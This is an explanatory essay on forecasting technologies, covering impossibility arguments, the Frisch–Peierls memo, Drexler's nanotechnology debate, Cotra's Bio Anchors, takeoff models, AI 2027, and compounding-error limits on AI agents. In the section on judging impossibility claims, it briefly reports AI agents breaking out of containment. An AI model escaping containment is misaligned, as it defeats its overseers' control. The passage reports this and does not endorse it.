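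In that article Newcomb allowed for "some new metal or some new force". Elsewhere he was more confident, and wrote that the impossibility of long-distance flight by known means was about as completely proven as any physical fact could be. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted that judgment just after an aviator had flown more than 1,000 miles.

Another astronomer, William Pickering, made a similar mistake after the first aeroplanes had flown. He reasoned that the power needed rises with the cube of the speed, so if 30 horsepower gives 40 miles per hour, then 100 miles per hour takes 30 × 2.5³, or about 470 horsepower. He therefore saw no hope of an aeroplane racing a locomotive. But the cube law holds only if the aeroplane's shape stays the same. In 1912 a streamlined French monoplane passed 100 miles per hour with less than half that power.

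Newcomb would have had to rule out every shape, material and engine to prove that no flying machine could carry a person, while the Wright brothers had to find only one combination that worked. So an impossibility argument is most reliable when it rests on a law that every design must obey, as the argument against perpetual motion machines does. It is much weaker when it starts from a particular design, because its author may just have failed to think of a better one. People who argue that something is feasible need only one design, but every essential part of it has to work.

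### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

In early 1940, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls told the British government that an atomic bomb was possible. They had no trend to extrapolate, so they used nuclear physics to estimate the critical mass, the amount of pure uranium-235 needed to sustain a fast chain reaction.

Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 at about 600 grams. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, puts the modern value at about 46 kilograms, 77 times as much. The two physicists had overestimated how readily uranium-235 undergoes fission, which was then known only roughly. They still concluded correctly that a bomb was feasible, and their memorandum led to the British nuclear programme, which later merged with the Manhattan Project.

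The conclusion held because it didn't depend on the exact mass. An aircraft only had to be able to carry the weapon, and 46 kilograms of uranium is a small load for a bomber. A second error by the same factor would have brought the figure to about 3.5 tonnes, far more than the Manhattan Project produced during the war. Frisch and Peierls didn't follow Drexler's rule about pessimistic values, since their uncertain number was much too favourable, and they were lucky that the true mass was still small enough. The same error would have made a forecast of the bomb's cost or completion date badly wrong, because both depended heavily on how much uranium the factories had to separate.

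### The dispute over molecular manufacturing

In his 1992 technical book *Nanosystems*, Drexler applied exploratory engineering to factories that build objects by pressing reactive molecules into place. According to Rintamaki's *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (2024), each machine would perform more than a million operations a second, and a factory would assemble a kilogram of products in under three hours.

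Heat is an obvious objection, since it makes small parts shake. The typical displacement of an arm's tip is

√(kT/s),

where s is the arm's stiffness and kT, the thermal energy, is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the tip moves by about 0.02 nanometres. Drexler wanted to position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, five times as much. An arm a tenth as stiff would move by 0.064 nanometres and would often miss. This is why his designs use diamond-like materials, which are extremely stiff.

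The speed also looks plausible in theory. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so placing them one at a time in 10,000 seconds would take 5 × 10¹⁵ arms, each performing a million operations a second. The arm in *Nanosystems* has about 4 million atoms, so 5 × 10¹⁵ of them would weigh only 0.4 grams, not counting the machinery that powers, cools and supplies them.

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering carbon-60, attacked the idea of self-replicating mechanical nanobots in *Scientific American* in 2001. He had two main objections. To control a reaction, a machine would have to hold about ten atoms at once, and there isn't room for that many manipulators ("fat fingers"). The atoms would also stick to the manipulators and not come off in the right place ("sticky fingers"). Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote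 him as saying that such nanobots were "simply not possible". They set this beside his remark a year earlier that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong.

Drexler answered that his method needs control of only about three atoms at a time, and that experiments had already placed single atoms. He also told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, that his proposal doesn't include a universal assembler that could make any possible object. When they debated again in 2003, Smalley accepted that enzymes build molecules precisely but argued that they need water, and that this ruled out many of the products Drexler had in mind. Drexler replied that his machines would guide reactions mechanically rather than work like enzymes in solution.

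Also in 2003, a Japanese group used a microscope's tip to lift single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back, at −195 °C. This is strong evidence against any general claim that atoms stick too much to be placed mechanically, but much weaker evidence that Drexler's factories would work, because they need motors, arms and supply systems that all work together. Rintamaki thinks Drexler won the debate, but reports that by 2024 nobody had built a motor this way, and that a detailed 2008 proposal for building diamond had no published experimental follow-up.

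The physicist Richard Jones, a critic of Drexler's approach, grants in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that Drexler's book *Nanosystems* has no obvious fatal errors and doesn't obviously break physical laws. Consistent with this, a US National Academies committee reviewing the federal nanotechnology programme found in 2006 that people could do the theoretical calculations but could not yet reliably predict the speeds, error rates and efficiencies that systems like Drexler's would actually reach. The committee recommended funding research that produced experimental demonstrations linked to the theoretical models.

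Error rates show why the committee wanted experiments. If the chance of misplacing an atom is one in a million, only about 2 percent of arms with 4 million atoms come out perfect, compared with 96 percent if the chance is one in 100 million. The chance of a wrong reaction falls exponentially with the extra energy the reaction needs. At room temperature, an energy difference of about 3 percent of a carbon–carbon bond changes that chance a hundredfold, and quantum-chemical calculations are often off by that much. *Nanosystems* allows for errors with spare parts and with machines that shut down when they fail, but the number of spares a factory needs depends on the error rate. Frisch and Peierls could be wrong about the critical mass by a factor of 77 and still be right that a bomb was possible, but here, as in the rocket equation, the uncertain number is in an exponent, so a small error in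 it can change the result greatly.

### Why feasibility gives no date

None of these calculations gives a date for when a technology will be built. Drexler describes his method as finding the "timeless implications of known physical law", and its second step deliberately allows designs that nobody has the tools to make. Getting the tools can take a long time. The electrical relay was known in the 1820s and the idea of a programmable mechanical computer soon afterwards, as MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* notes, but engineers didn't build computers out of relays until about a century later. The same article estimated that the products of molecular manufacturing were probably a few decades away, but this was a guess about research and didn't follow from the physics.

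Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, points out that people foresaw flight and nuclear weapons but not that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945. Some expected them decades too early, and others far too late. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901, two years before their first flight, that people would not fly for fifty years.

Clarke understood rockets far better than Campbell did, but the accuracy of his dates was also mixed. In a novel he wrote in 1947, a rocket hits the Moon in 1959, which was correct, but people reach orbit in 1970 and the Moon in 1978, each about nine years late. He also expected space flight to be cheaper than it was. In the introduction to his book on the limits of the possible, excerpted in Arsov's *Quotes* (2025), he wrote that he was concerned only "with what, not with when". He could calculate the mass of a Moon rocket from the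 rocket equation, but he couldn't have used it to predict that the United States would decide in 1961 to pay for one.

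## Turning a causal model into a date

Physics can show that a technology is possible. A date also requires knowing how much of some resource the technology takes and how fast people are acquiring it. If the supply grows by a constant factor every year, the wait is

years = log(amount needed / amount available now) / log(yearly growth factor).

The best-known forecasts of this kind are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The resource in these forecasts is computation.

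### Moravec's forecast for 2010

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second. He based the estimate on the retina, the part whose computations scientists understood best. He then extended a chart of computer speeds, arguing at length that the trend would hold, and concluded that supercomputers would match the brain's computing power by about 2010. He expected human-level AI at about the same time.

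Yudkowsky retells the story of Moravec's forecast in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which is mostly an imaginary dialogue. Supercomputers reached 10¹³ operations a second in 2008, so Moravec's extrapolation of computing power was almost perfect, but the human-level AI he forecast for 2010 did not arrive. His estimate of the brain's computing power was probably not the main problem, because a hundredfold error in it would have moved his date by only about seven years.

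Moravec left out training. Modern AI systems learn by processing enormous amounts of data, which takes far more computation than running the finished system. Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (2022), published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020. Training it on the kind of computer that runs it would have taken tens to hundreds of years.

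### The Bio Anchors report

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to include training in a long report usually called Bio Anchors, which she released with the post *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She asked in what year an AI project could afford the computation to train a transformative model. Her main estimate of the computation needed has four steps:

1. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses. Each passes on a signal about once a second, and a signal is worth roughly one arithmetic operation, so the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second.
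2. Human designs are often less efficient than nature's, so an AI would need ten times as many, or 10¹⁶.
3. A neural network performs about ten operations for each of its adjustable weights, so the model would have about 10¹⁵ weights. GPT-3 had about 10¹¹.
4. By the scaling laws of the time, training such a model takes about H × 10³⁰ operations, where H is the "effective horizon" in seconds.

The effective horizon, H, is how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It is under a second for playing a slot machine and may be ten years for founding a company. It is different from METR's time horizon. Nobody knew the right value of H, so Cotra used three ranges. The middle of her medium range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 30,000 seconds, or a little over eight hours, which gives 3 × 10³⁴ operations for training, compared with about 10²³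 for GPT-3.

She added three other comparisons with biology. The table shows all six estimates, with median values from Epoch AI, which summarised the report in 2022, and weights from Astral Codex Ten. (Epoch AI lists the weights for the short and long horizons the other way round.)

| Comparison | What it assumes | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Training takes roughly what one brain computes by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
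| Neural network, short horizon | H is between 1 second and 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | H is between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | H is between 12 days and 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes what all animals with neurons have ever computed | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

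The last 10 percent of the weight went to the possibility that all six are too low.

The evolution figure multiplies 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²⁰ animals alive at a time and 10⁵ operations a second for each animal, as if all of them were nematode worms. The lifetime figure starts from 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. By the numbers above, a brain performs only about 10²⁴ operations in that time, ten times what GPT-3 took. If that were enough, some laboratory would probably have built a transformative model by accident, so Cotra raised the median to 10²⁸ and gave the lifetime figure little weight.

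The other half of the report forecasts the supply of computation from three trends. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, and Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and its cost to double every two years after that, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to three years.

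In a simplified version of her model, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025. If algorithms have become four times as efficient since 2020, those operations are equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁷ at 2020 efficiency. Spending then grows by a factor of 1.41 a year, computation per dollar by 1.32 and algorithmic efficiency by about 1.32, so effective compute grows by 1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32, or about 2.5. The medium-horizon estimate is 19 million times the effective compute available in 2025, so reaching it at that growth rate takes about 19 years, until 2044. The cap on spending adds about a year.

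The full model combined all six estimates, each with a wide range. It gave a 10 percent chance that the computation would be affordable by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and about 78 percent by 2100.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argued in late 2021 that this method could not produce a date, because a forecaster would have to know three things: how much computing power will be available, how much people will know about algorithms and cognition, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of that knowledge. Computing power can be graphed, but knowledge is much harder to measure, and he wrote that "we know almost nothing" about how the two trade off.

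Cotra's lowest and highest median estimates of the compute required differ by 13 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it will take 33 years to grow from the lowest to the highest, and even a perfect forecast of computing power would not narrow the gap between the estimates.

Yudkowsky also denied that the brain is a useful guide to the missing function. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that chips and neurons use energy differently. He argued that they also use computation differently, and that comparing them by computation seems more reasonable only because people understand so little about either.

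Alexander parodied such forecasts on Astral Codex Ten by imagining a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that people will have spaceships once they build ships as large as the Moon. The longest ship in 1858 was about 200 metres long, and ship lengths were doubling roughly every 18 years. The scientist uses a figure for the Moon's diameter that is ten times too small, calculates that ships need 10.8 more doublings, and arrives at 2052. The trend he measured is real, but making ships larger would not enable them to travel through space.

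Cotra's model represents better algorithms only as a factor that reduces the computation required. Yudkowsky argued that if algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, a researcher limited to the techniques of 2006 should have been able to match any AI of 2021 with around 50 times as much computing power. He considered this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. He expected AGI to come from a method that uses computation in a way Cotra's model doesn't describe.

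### The replies

*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), by Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, treats the report mainly as a way to bound the date of transformative AI. Training one gigantic model is a crude route to transformative AI, and somebody may find a cheaper one before anyone can afford to train such a model, so the calculation gives a "soft upper bound". Cotra had made a similar argument in the report, but she also thought that data, testing or regulation might cause delays in the near term, and she treated her median as a rough central estimate.

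The crude route gives an upper bound on the date only if it works. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and suspected that a GPT-style model scaled to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design would probably work, given enough computation and decades of further ideas. The evidence so far favours Karnofsky, since models descended from GPT-3 now complete software tasks that take skilled people more than a day. However, those models are also trained by reinforcement learning and use extra computation to reason before they answer, so they aren't an exact test of the design Yudkowsky doubted.

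Karnofsky also answered the comparison with electrical power, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He would take power seriously as a measure if AI systems improved steadily as they used more of it, and if they had shown insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses. He thought computation roughly met those conditions. This is a reasonable defence of computation as the measure, but it doesn't establish how much computation is enough.

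Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had advised Cotra, offered evidence from chess about the role of algorithms. A team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power by using modern software, or at less than a thousandth of the cost by using modern hardware. By this measure, hardware mattered far more than software. Software mattered far more for reaching the standard of 2015, which nobody could do by running the 1995 program on more computers. Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that each algorithm improves with computation only up to some point, and that new algorithms mostly raise that point. If he is right, Yudkowsky's test shows that old algorithms stop improving, but computation could still determine how fast AI progresses as long as researchers find new algorithms in time.

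The two sides also disagreed about what past failed forecasts imply. Yudkowsky cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that every forecast puts human-level AI 30 years away, which Cotra's median of 32 years nearly matched. Karnofsky replied that the record of forecasts fits the rule poorly, and that people who used Cotra's report had reached medians ranging from under 15 to 40 years. He even considered Moravec's forecast impressive, because the usual alternative in 1988 was to assume that human-level AI was not near.

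Yudkowsky expected AGI well before 2050, partly because he thought researchers would find better methods than scaling up the ones they had. He gave no distribution of dates, so his forecast is harder to score. Moravec's biological forecast was too early, as Astral Codex Ten points out, so the past failures of such forecasts were not evidence that the 2050 forecast was too late.

### Checking the inputs

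Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) compares the forecast with events. It relies on John Crox, who in 2025 used Epoch AI's measurements to update a later model built on Cotra's. According to the review, effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and her successor had expected 3.6-fold. They were close on spending and the price of computation, but they ignored the growing length of training runs and badly underestimated algorithmic progress. Algorithmic efficiency rose by 200 percent a year, while they had expected 30 percent.

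GPT-3's 10²³ operations are twelve orders of magnitude short of 10³⁵, which is roughly the middle of Cotra's estimates. The time needed to close that gap depends heavily on the growth rate.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

The figure of 3.6 is probably higher than Cotra expected. Her inputs for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.5, as calculated above, and Crox gives about the same figure for the successor model. A rate of 2.5 also leads to 2050, close to the median she published, while 3.6 would have led to 2042. The review also uses 3.6 for the measured growth in physical computation, so it may have confused the two numbers. Starting from 2.5, correcting only algorithmic progress raises growth to 5.8-fold and brings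 the date forward to 2036. Algorithmic progress was still the largest single error, but there were others.

All these calculations assume constant growth, which is a simplification. Spending on training can't keep multiplying once a single project costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and Crox assumed that growth would slow before then. Growth has also been uneven. In February 2026, two forecasters at the nonprofit AI Futures Project estimated that no leading company had yet done a training run much larger than that of GPT-4.5, which was released a year earlier.

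Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI, who retrained six image-recognition systems. The best system of 2019 matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 system, with 44 times less computation, so the computation required had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between two and three years because researchers can improve directly on a narrow benchmark, but not on a transformative model that nobody has trained.

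Her adjustment explains only part of the error. Halving the compute requirement every 16 months means a factor of about 1.7 a year, still far below the measured 3. Later research found that the rate of improvement differs by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one. Christiano's chess example had the same feature. How quickly algorithms seem to improve depends on whether one measures the compute they need to repeat an old result or how far they can get beyond it.

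A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure may have favoured a respectable-sounding date, and that if Cotra had started with faster algorithms, she might have adjusted something else to compensate. Alexander replied that she had little room to do this, because hardly any other research on the speed of algorithmic progress existed. The reader pointed out that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes, none of them simply faster algorithms, so the model could have produced other dates. Neither could settle what would have happened with different data.

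The demand side may have a problem too. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander highlights commenter David Schneider-Joseph's point that Cotra's estimate of AI's efficiency in 2020, relative to the brain, drew on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons had little to do with the AI algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. If algorithmic progress halves the compute required every two and a half years, 20 years of it reduces the requirement by a factor of 256. If nobody can say which year's algorithms the estimate describes, it is uncertain by that factor, or about six years of growth at the rate Cotra expected.

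The review therefore shows that Cotra chose useful quantities to forecast but got one of them badly wrong. It can't yet show that her threshold was right, because six years of growth at 10.7-fold a year covers only a little more than six of the twelve orders of magnitude, and nobody knows whether transformative AI requires the rest. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, Moravec will have predicted about half the actual wait and Cotra about three times the actual wait.

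Yudkowsky's objection still stands in this form. Alexander sees the smooth progress since 2020 as evidence against Yudkowsky, because no new approach has made Cotra's measure useless. Critics of Alexander's review reply that reasoning models, which improve by using more computation when they answer, are the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted.

### When AI speeds up its own development

In Bio Anchors, AI doesn't help anyone build better AI until the transformative model exists. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, removed that assumption in his 2023 report *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. In his model, AI gradually takes over research tasks in both hardware and software. According to Astral Codex Ten, this change moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

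Davidson's main interest was how quickly AI would go from being able to do 20 percent of the cognitive work in the economy, measured by its value in 2020, to being able to do all of it. In the abstract of his report, published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), he estimates that training a system that can do all of this work takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that can do 20 percent. If effective compute grew a steady 2.5-fold a year, that increase would take ten years. The model's median was three years, which requires average growth of more than 21-fold a year. Growth is faster in the model because investment increases once AI is obviously valuable, and because AI does research itself.

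The size of this feedback depends mostly on how quickly research gets harder. Economists call models of this sort "semi-endogenous", because growth comes partly from inside the model, in this case from research, and each further improvement takes more work. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and Q all the research done so far. In a simplified version,

A is proportional to Q^r,

where r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can do twice as much research per year. The growth rate of A is then

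g = g₀ × A^(1 − 1/r),

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start, when A is 1. If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down. If r is exactly 1, efficiency keeps doubling at regular intervals.

Davidson's model starts with r at 1.25. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/1.25), or 1.74, times as much research as the last, but effectively twice as many researchers are available to do it. Each doubling therefore takes 13 percent less time than the one before. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research as the last, and so takes 19 percent longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months in both cases.

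| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Total time for a 32-fold gain | Total time for a 1,024-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.7 months | 23 months | 35 months |
| 0.8 | 29 months | 44 months | 148 months |

The two cases reach the first doubling at the same time, the second about two months apart, and the tenth more than nine years apart. With r at 1.25, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 46 months, so it must stop applying before then, but it can't be used to work out when.

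The assumption that twice the efficiency means twice the research is also doubtful, because AI researchers have to run experiments as well as think, and experiments need chips. Suppose experiments become the bottleneck, so that doubling software efficiency raises the effective amount of research by only 41 percent (a factor of the square root of 2). With r at 1.25, each doubling still takes 1.74 times as much work as the last, but research capacity is only 1.41 times as large, so the doubling takes 23 percent longer. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 2. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how fast research gets harder and how much it depends on experiments, and there is little direct evidence on either for a world where AI does most of the research.

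Crox's update of Davidson's model changed both the growth rates and the threshold for full automation. The new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. To get to around 2030, he also estimated that the best systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, which implied that full automation would require 2 × 10³² operations instead of Davidson's 10³⁶. Around half of the total change came from this estimate, which was largely a judgement, although Astral Codex Ten credits the new date to Epoch AI's growth figures.

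### The AI 2027 models

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. One of the timeline models behind it extrapolated METR's time horizons to the point where AI could replace the best programmers. It gave considerable weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

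In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of these models. He objected that there was little evidence for the superexponential curve, and that the curve largely determined the result because it reaches an infinite horizon within a fixed time from almost any starting point. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. An AI that starts with a 15-minute horizon reaches a working year (2,000 hours) after about 34 months. An AI that starts with a tenth of that horizon, 90 seconds, gets there only three months later. On an ordinary exponential with the same first doubling, it would be 15 months behind. He also showed that a graph the project had shared did not match its model's output.

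The project's forecasters accepted that the graph was wrong and corrected several other errors, but defended the shape of the curve. They argued that people can carry on with projects of almost any length, so an AI that matched people at everything would have no limit on its horizon, and the curve must bend upwards before that point. This is a fair reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't support 10 percent in particular or a bend that begins now. METR's later results don't settle the question, since an ordinary exponential with a shorter doubling time would also produce them.

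In December 2025 the project released a new model with an explicit feedback loop. AI first automates coding, then improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Research in the model depends on both coding labour and computation for experiments, so even a very large supply of AI programmers speeds it up only to a limited extent. As in the simple equation above, progress then accelerates only if AI's research ability grows faster than new ideas get harder to find.

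The scenario also contained many specific predictions about 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, scored their own work and found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, they revised this to about 75 percent in a preliminary analysis. Some of the individual results were:

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
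|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Weighting each category of prediction equally gives 65 percent, while averaging the individual predictions in the original grading gave 75 percent, and their median was 84 percent. For time horizons, the score depends on which forecast is used for comparison. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty graph.

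Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, including the arrival of AI agents that were useful to programmers but little used by other people. They estimated that AI was speeding up AI research by less than predicted, mainly because they now thought the speedup at the start of 2025 had been smaller than they had assumed. Their estimate for the end of the year was therefore close to their original estimate for the beginning.

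That last measure matters most for the rest of the scenario, because nearly all the acceleration in *AI 2027* comes from AI doing research. AI contributed too little to research in 2025 to show whether this feedback grows or fades, so the scores mostly measure how well the forecasters extended trends over nine months.

At 65 percent of the original pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 percent, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. But the forecasters expected growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers to slow. After using their new model to account for this, they moved the earlier estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their personal forecasts in February 2026 were later still. Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's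 was the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later.

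## Judging claims that a capability is out of reach

People also use gears-level models to argue that an existing technology will never do something because of how it works. These claims usually concern one design rather than a law that every design must obey, so they can fail the way Newcomb's argument about flying machines did. A forecaster can test such a claim in five steps:

1. Name the mechanism that would block the capability.
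2. Derive the limit from it, with numbers if possible.
3. List what the derivation assumes.
4. Ask what would get around each assumption.
5. Find something that people would observe early on if the claim were false.

The fifth step works only if the person making the claim names the observation in advance and says what she would conclude from it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago many computer scientists said they would start to worry when AI agents broke out of containment or solved Millennium Prize problems (famous open problems in mathematics). Both things have now happened. He complains that people keep responding to such news by naming a new test, which they later replace too.

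### Errors that compound

In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models could not give long answers reliably without a major redesign. He pointed out that a model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In his view, every token has some chance of making the answer wrong, and an answer that goes wrong stays wrong.

If each step succeeds with probability p, then n steps all succeed with probability p^n.

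| Chance of success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing a task falls exponentially with the number of steps. It reaches 50 percent at about 0.69/(1 − p) steps, which is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. A tenfold cut in the error rate therefore makes tasks ten times as long feasible. Even if the derivation is correct, it sets no maximum task length unless something also stops p from rising.

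The formula treats errors as independent. Suppose instead that a model never fails a step on half of its tasks and succeeds at each step with probability 0.98 on the other half. The average is still 0.99 per step, but the model completes 57 percent of 100-step tasks, not the 37 percent given by the formula.

The argument that errors compound over many steps also assumes that they are never corrected. If a model corrects 90 percent of its mistakes, an error rate of 1 percent becomes 0.1 percent, and success over 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. A model that writes software can do this by running the program, reading the error message and trying again. Attempting each step three times and taking the majority answer would cut a 1 percent error rate to 0.03 percent, but only if the attempts fail independently. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's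 data in which a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result 83 percent of the time, against about 60 percent expected from independent attempts. Repetition therefore helps less than the simple calculation suggests, and checking the work against something outside the model is probably more valuable.

Finally, the formula treats the error rate as fixed, both within a task and from one model to the next.

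LeCun's argument describes some models fairly well. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models, nearly all from 2024, on artificial tasks in which a program could check every step. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a curve of the form p^n fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold. Models that made one mistake rarely recovered. In the most realistic task, a model had to follow a hidden chain by looking up one link at a time. Seven of the nine models always succeeded when the chain had two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time when it had sixteen.

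But the error rate in these tests wasn't constant. One model, Qwen2.5-72B, followed 87 percent of eight-link chains. If its error rate had stayed the same, it would have followed 0.87², or 76 percent, of the sixteen-link chains, but it followed only 13 percent. In long tasks generally, accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last. Mittal also gave the models a shortened history of their work, in case long texts were causing the errors, but success then fell faster with length.

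The assumption of a single p makes a large difference in Mittal's own projection. Mittal projects 42 percent success at eight steps and 24 percent at 100, from an average reliability of 0.61 per step. If every step had that reliability, success would be 0.61^8, or about 2 percent, at eight steps and practically zero at 100. The projected figures make sense only as an average over models and tasks with very different reliabilities, some close to 1.

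If LeCun was wrong, we would expect models to recover from mistakes and complete steadily longer tasks. Both signs appeared early. A revised version of METR's first paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), compared failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and a newer model. The newer model adapted to its mistakes much better, while the older one tended to repeat actions that had already failed.

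The 50 percent time horizon then grew 32-fold between March 2025 and November 2026, to as much as 27 hours. If models still made errors at the March 2025 rate and never recovered from them, they would complete a 27-hour task about once in 6 billion attempts. METR changed its tasks in between, but no plausible correction for that is large enough to explain the difference. These models still write one token after another, which is the mechanism LeCun named, even if a defender could argue that reinforcement learning and long reasoning before an answer amount to the redesign he asked for.

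The weaker claim that models at any given time are far less reliable on long tasks than on short ones still holds. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that an 80 percent horizon is four to six times shorter than a 50 percent one. This gap matters when deciding what to delegate to a model this year, but it does not limit what later models can do.

### The same formula as a measure of progress

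The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used LeCun's mathematics to describe how models improve. He proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. Success then falls like the radioactivity of a sample:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50 percent time horizon. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. If it has a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25 percent chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

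The formula gives the horizon at any success rate from one measured horizon. The 99 percent horizon is 1/69 of the 50 percent horizon, so an agent with a 27-hour half-life would complete 99 percent of tasks that take a person 23 minutes. If horizons double every seven months, agents reach 99 percent success on tasks of a given length about three and a half years after they reach 50 percent. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay is 22 months.

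Ord thought his curve, which assumes a constant failure rate, fitted METR's data on AI agents about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter. Human results didn't fit his curve. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate implies 0.4 percent success on 12-hour tasks, but the actual figure was above 20 percent. (Ord's text gives the implied figure as 6.25 percent, apparently by mistake.) He suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the data mixed people of different abilities.

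*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a LessWrong post, offers another explanation, which doesn't involve subtasks. It treats each task like a chess opponent, where the chance of winning depends on the ratio of the players' strengths. In the simplest version, the chance of success is h/(h + t).

| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Success with a constant failure rate | Success with the chess-style formula |
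|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| 1/4 | 84% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% |
| 32 | About 1 in 4 billion | 3% |

The two formulas give similar predictions for tasks shorter than the horizon but very different ones for tasks 32 times as long as the horizon. Claims that long tasks are out of reach depend on those longer-range predictions. The best model in METR's early data had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of almost exactly a quarter. That ratio fits the chess-style formula slightly better, although Ord put the difference within the margin of error.

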